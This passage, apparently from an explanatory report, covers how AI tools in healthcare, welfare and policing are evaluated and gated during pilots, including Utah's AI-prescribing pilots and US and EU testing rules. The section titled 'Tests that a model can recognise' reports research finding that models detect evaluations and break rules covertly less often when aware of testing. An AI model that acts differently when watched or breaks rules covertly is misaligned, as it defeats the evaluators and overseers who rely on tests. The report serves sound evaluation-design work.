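A risk score from 1 to 20 can only be too high or too low, but a paragraph of medical advice can give the right diagnosis, the wrong dose and an unnecessary test, and leave out the most important question. An AUC can't be calculated for such advice, and evaluators have to decide what counts as an error before they can count any. The Penda audit and the Kenyan panel defined errors differently and produced very different results for the same version of the same tool.

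Reading free text is also slow, so some evaluators use language models as raters. Korom and colleagues found that error ratings from two OpenAI models matched doctors' ratings slightly more often than the doctors' ratings matched one another. The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the doctors' ratings did, possibly because a language model had already prompted the clinicians to write the kind of notes that language models rate highly. Model raters can help search thousands of records for likely mistakes, but a service that relied on them alone would be using one model to evaluate another.

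Users can also use a language model in ways that nobody tested. Clinicians chose the prompt in the on-request version of AI Consult, but the Kenyan panel reviewed only the longest type of response, the "comprehensive" consult. By September 2024, clinicians used that prompt alone in 8.6% of the visits where they used the tool, and a short summary alone in 57.9%. The 7.8% rate of harmful advice comes from a type of response that clinicians by then rarely requested on its own. Short summaries might include less harmful advice because they make fewer suggestions, but they might also leave out more warnings.

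Obong'o and colleagues also recorded hundreds of uses in telemedicine and in check-ups for healthy babies, and a few in dental and ultrasound visits. In child protection, a social worker could ask a general-purpose assistant to summarise a police interview, which a risk score cannot do. By logging what people ask for, a service could see when use has moved beyond what it tested.

The model can also change. Allegheny County decided when to replace its risk model, but the Wisconsin hospital had no control over updates to its note-taker and no guarantee of being told about them. Afshar and Baumann point out that the product in week 15 might not work the same way as in week 2. Their team checked every two weeks for sudden shifts in how much people used the software and how long they spent on notes. Consultant360 reports that they found none. But an update that made the software invent more symptoms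 might not change either measure.

Even the Penda trial leaves some doubt about which model it tested. The paper lists the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began on 22 April, so either the model changed in the early weeks or the date is imprecise. OpenAI had released stronger models before the results appeared in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better and describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time. They are probably right about average quality, but a new model can also introduce faults the old one did not have.

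Repeating a full trial after every update would be impractical. A service could instead keep a few hundred difficult past cases with agreed answers, test each new version on them, and then run it silently beside the old one for a week. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so a week would provide plenty of cases. Reviewers could concentrate on those where the two versions disagreed.

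### Tests that a model can recognise

Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, whereas a fixed risk score gives the same output for the same input in either setting. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group.

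Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their reasoning showed awareness of being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove that awareness, covert rule-breaking increased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

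These findings give most reason to doubt tests that use invented cases, such as the trials of prompts in Penda's sandbox. An invented case written in neat, complete sentences looks very different from a hurried note full of local abbreviations. A model might identify the invented case as a test, and even if it did not, its performance on tidy notes would be a poor guide to how it handles messy ones.

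They cast much less doubt on the two 2025 Penda studies. In shadow mode, the model received the same kind of notes from the same clinics, with the same instructions, as it did when clinicians could see its advice, so it had little evidence that anyone was studying it. The experiments on rule-breaking also used situations designed to tempt a model to deceive, and they do not show that a model gives worse medical advice when it believes a patient is real.

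The problem would be greater with an assistant that could act on its own, such as a future version that could order blood tests and read the results. In a silent trial, the software would have to block its orders, and the model could detect that no results came back. Its behaviour in the trial might then be a poor guide to its behaviour on a ward. Evaluators could supply simulated results, but those would have to be convincing. They could also compare the assistant's orders in the silent trial with those in its first weeks of supervised use.

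## Who decides whether a trial advances, pauses or stops

Evaluators can find faults in a tool, but they usually don't decide whether its rollout goes ahead. Amsterdam's officials dropped their welfare model at a decision point they had announced in advance. Chicago's police kept scoring people for more than three years after RAND published its results. Poor results are harder to ignore when the criteria for advancing are written down and specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the tool has met them.

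### What a usable gate contains

Suppose a hospital is running a silent trial of a ward alert and wants to start showing the alerts to nurses. It might set a gate under which the tool goes live if at least 20% of its first 400 hidden alerts are correct. The chief nurse would make the decision and could switch the tool off at any hour. This gate has a measure (the share of alerts that are correct), a threshold, a minimum number of cases, a named decision-maker and a way to withdraw the tool.

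Without the threshold, the project team could see a result of 14% and decide that it is good enough. The team could also stop counting after a lucky week if there were no minimum number of alerts. If 14% of the tool's alerts are correct in the long run, the tool has a 30% chance of reaching 20% on its first 20 alerts. On 400 alerts, that chance is less than 1 in 1,000.

The decision-maker should be someone who can refuse to let a trial continue without admitting a personal mistake, which often rules out the manager who bought the tool. If the tool is withdrawn, staff immediately need another way to do the work, and they must still have the skill to do it.

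Sweden's breast-screening trial came close to this model. It had a minimum detection rate, and researchers checked whether the trial was meeting it after 80,000 women had taken part. CANAIRI's planned guidance may settle what silent trials should measure, but each service will still have to choose its own thresholds, because it knows how many false alarms its staff can handle.

### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

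Utah has put more of its decision points in writing than most places. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a profession's regulator can agree to waive a state rule for one company, for up to 12 months at a time. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer health questions and upload photos of their face. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It may not prescribe tablets or treat severe acne.

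According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says instead that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th. According to the office's FAQ, two physicians, not one, approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final-stage checks are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

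The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), puts the safety protocol in an attached schedule based on the company's proposal. Nolla, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing must all agree in writing to any change to that protocol. The contract also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

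If physicians find no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the highest plausible rate is 3% under the rule of three. If they find none among 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. If 10,000 people later used the service, a 0.6% rate would mean 60 unsafe prescriptions. The state could reasonably accept that limit for an acne cream, since most mistakes would probably cause irritation or waste a few weeks, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

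If the physicians recognise only half of the unsafe prescriptions, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A physician who sees the same photographs and the same patient's answers as the AI also has little chance of noticing something the patient left out.

### Nolla's two thresholds

A pilot can leave the first stage only after showing at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, with no missed "hard stops", across hundreds of cases, according to the office's FAQ. Hard stops are rules that prevent the AI from prescribing, for example if a patient is pregnant or under 18. It is unclear how "hundreds of cases" fits with a first stage of 100 patients. If Nolla needs more than 100 cases, full review should last longer than the company and the press have described.

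The number of prescriptions reviewed affects how often a tool lands on the wrong side of the 95% threshold by chance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. A tool with a true agreement rate of 96% would have a 21% chance of missing the threshold on 100 prescriptions. One with a true rate of 93%, which should fail, would have a 29% chance of passing. With 500 prescriptions, those chances fall to about 11% and 4%.

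Agreement is also a limited measure of safety. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it, and a disagreement about two similar creams counts the same as one about a dangerous prescription. The pilot would produce better evidence if physicians wrote down their own choice before seeing the AI's, at least for some patients.

The rule on hard stops addresses the more serious mistakes, but a small pilot barely tests it because only patients who should trigger a hard stop count. If three of the first 100 applicants are pregnant and the AI stops all three, it could still miss up to 63% of pregnant applicants in the long run. If 15 of 500 are pregnant and it stops them all, that upper limit falls to 18%. Invented patients can test these rules much faster, and according to the office's FAQ, independent auditors will try to break the safeguards.

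By the last stage, physicians may never see most prescriptions. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 a month and two of them are unsafe. A 10% sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. The pilot then depends more on patients to report problems, including through the app's weekly check-ins.

### What can stop the acne pilot

Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Any such event immediately pauses the AI's power to prescribe alone and brings back physician approval of every prescription. A company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance, and the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

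This arrangement is better than in most of the pilots described so far, because the tool can move back a stage without the programme being cancelled. Its weakness is that the people responsible for finding problems have conflicts of interest. Fadul, the company's adviser, also belongs to the physician team overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The office has a duty to foster innovation as well as to protect the public. The independent audits should help with both conflicts if the auditors can see the decisions and not just the company's summaries.

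Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. The office's FAQ says that its pilots do not interfere with the Food and Drug Administration's authority, which leaves her question open.

### The earlier renewal pilot

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of drugs a clinician has already prescribed. The parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025. Physicians were to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review renewals for the next 1,000 after they were issued, and then check 5–10% each month.

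The table compares the gates in that agreement with those that officials and news reports describe for Nolla.

| Part of the gate | Doctronic, as first agreed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Physicians' agreement with the AI, its approval rate and technical success | Physicians' agreement with the AI, and missed hard stops |
| Threshold | No numbers | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
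| Minimum cases | 250 patients, then 1,000 | 100 patients, then up to the 500th or 600th |
| Decision-maker | State office | State office |
| Withdrawal | State or company can end the pilot at any time | A severe event restores full physician review, and the state can end the pilot at any time |

Doctronic's larger patient numbers allow a tighter limit on the overall error rate. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 1.2% if there are no errors among 250 patients, and 0.24% if there are none among 1,250. But the original list had nearly 200 drugs, so the first stage averaged little more than one patient per drug. The list included both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban, and apixaban could have moved to the next stage even if all 250 renewals were easy ones for blood-pressure tablets.

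The evidence in Doctronic's proposal also came mostly from a different task. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Those results provide little evidence of whether the AI would notice that a patient should stop taking a drug.

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), officials argued that patients were already safe because a physician still approved every renewal, and pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

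The officials had a good reason not to stop the first stage. Their reply was weaker on the board's main concern, which was what would happen when the AI could authorise renewals alone. They promised that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety", but did not say what level of agreement would be enough.

The state later tightened its rules for advancing, so each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The medical board set up a working group that meets with the office regularly and comments on new proposals. These changes address the kind of weakness criticized in the letter, though it is unclear how far the letter caused them.

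About three months after the tool went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The update did not include the number of renewals the AI had handled, which makes "no serious incidents" hard to interpret.

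The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. It may therefore have to decide whether to loosen oversight before it knows what patients gain. Neither pilot has a control group, so even the later data may not show whether the AI improves patients' health.

In a third pilot, with Legion Health, an AI chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must hand any case with signs of suicidal thoughts or mania to a human, and that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three working days. Rules for handing cases to a human should also set deadlines based on how dangerous a delay would be.

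### Legal duties and exemptions

Utah's gates come from contracts with individual companies. The main general rules for American federal agencies are in memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its users and give people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

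The memo exempts pilots from these minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Agencies should still let people opt in where possible and follow the minimum practices where practicable. Some exemption makes sense, since an agency cannot report how a tool performs in real use before anyone has used it. But the memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. The exemption also applies when an agency knows least about the tool, and a wrong decision harms a person as much in a pilot as in a full rollout.

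The memo would cover a veterans' hospital or the FBI, but it does not bind private hospitals, city police forces or county child-protection agencies, which run most of the American tools described here.

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules for developers who want to test a high-risk system, such as one used in policing or decisions about welfare benefits, in real conditions before putting it on the market. The developer must send a plan to a national authority, which generally has 30 days to object. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. If there is a serious incident and the developer cannot fix the problem immediately, it must suspend or end the test.

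People in the test must give informed consent and may leave at any time. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must have no negative effect on the people in it, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. The first condition seems to allow a silent trial but not tests like London's, in which officers stopped 14 people after false matches.

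The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The testing rules are in a separate chapter, which appears to have kept its August 2026 date, so until the postponed duties apply, developers may face stricter rules when testing a system than when selling it.

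Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, takes another approach with its AI Airlock, which began in 2024. The regulator works with small groups of companies to find out what evidence their products would need. One early project looked at software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. Utah suspends a rule to observe the effects, but the Airlock leaves the rules in force and does not approve participating products. A company that wants to test an unapproved device on patients must still notify the MHRA, which can object. The scheme does not cover crime-prediction and child-welfare tools because they are not medical devices.

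### People who cannot opt out

Nolla's patients choose to enrol and can ask for a human clinician at any time. A mother whose neighbour has reported her to child protection has no such choice, and neither does a man whose face matches a police watchlist. Even if the mother could refuse the score, the agency would still use the same records to decide whether to investigate her.

In 2015, New Zealand officials planned to give a risk score to about 60,000 children born that year, take no action on the scores, and check two years later which children had suffered abuse. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study. She wrote on the official papers that these were children, "not lab rats", according to the news site Stuff.

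The planned study was a silent trial, and Tolley had two reasonable objections to it: the families had not agreed to take part, and the government would have held a list of children it believed to be in danger without acting on it. Supporters could reply that the scores were unproven and that the children would have received the same help without the study. But the more accurate the scores turned out to be, the worse it would look to have withheld them. In Kenya, a patient died after Penda's software had hidden several correct warnings from the clinician.

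A government can reduce this problem and still test the tool. It can measure accuracy by scoring children born several years earlier, whose outcomes it already knows. It can then check the tool on live data in a silent trial lasting only a month. Neither test requires waiting for a child to come to harm. The same objection would still apply to the hidden scores, but only for that month.

Supporters of trials also reply that an untested rollout is an experiment with no comparison group and often no plan for stopping. In Allegheny County, the tool gave some wrong scores for 17 months after launch, and a short silent trial would probably have revealed the fault. The families in those reports had no more choice than the New Zealand families would have had.

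This argument is strong against an agency that has already decided to use a tool, but it does not show that the agency should use the tool at all. It also does not justify a badly designed trial, which can expose people to harm while revealing little.

People seem to judge trials more harshly than rollouts. In surveys published by Michelle Meyer and colleagues in 2019, people often objected to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would have accepted either one for everyone. A minister who blocks a trial may therefore get more public credit than one who blocks an untested launch.

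A trial limited to volunteers in these services would often include few of the people whom the tool affects most. Parents who expect a high score, for example, would be more likely to refuse. Allegheny County can let new parents opt out of scoring in Hello Baby, a voluntary support programme, because a family that refuses loses only an offer of help. An agency can't give the same choice to a parent suspected of violence.

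Where individual consent is impossible, an agency can still publish its plan, ask affected families what they would consider a serious harm, and give people a way to challenge a decision. It can also give someone outside the agency the power to stop the trial. These steps are not consent, since a parent who objects to the whole idea will still be scored. They would be just as useful before a full rollout, when agencies often don't have to consult anyone.
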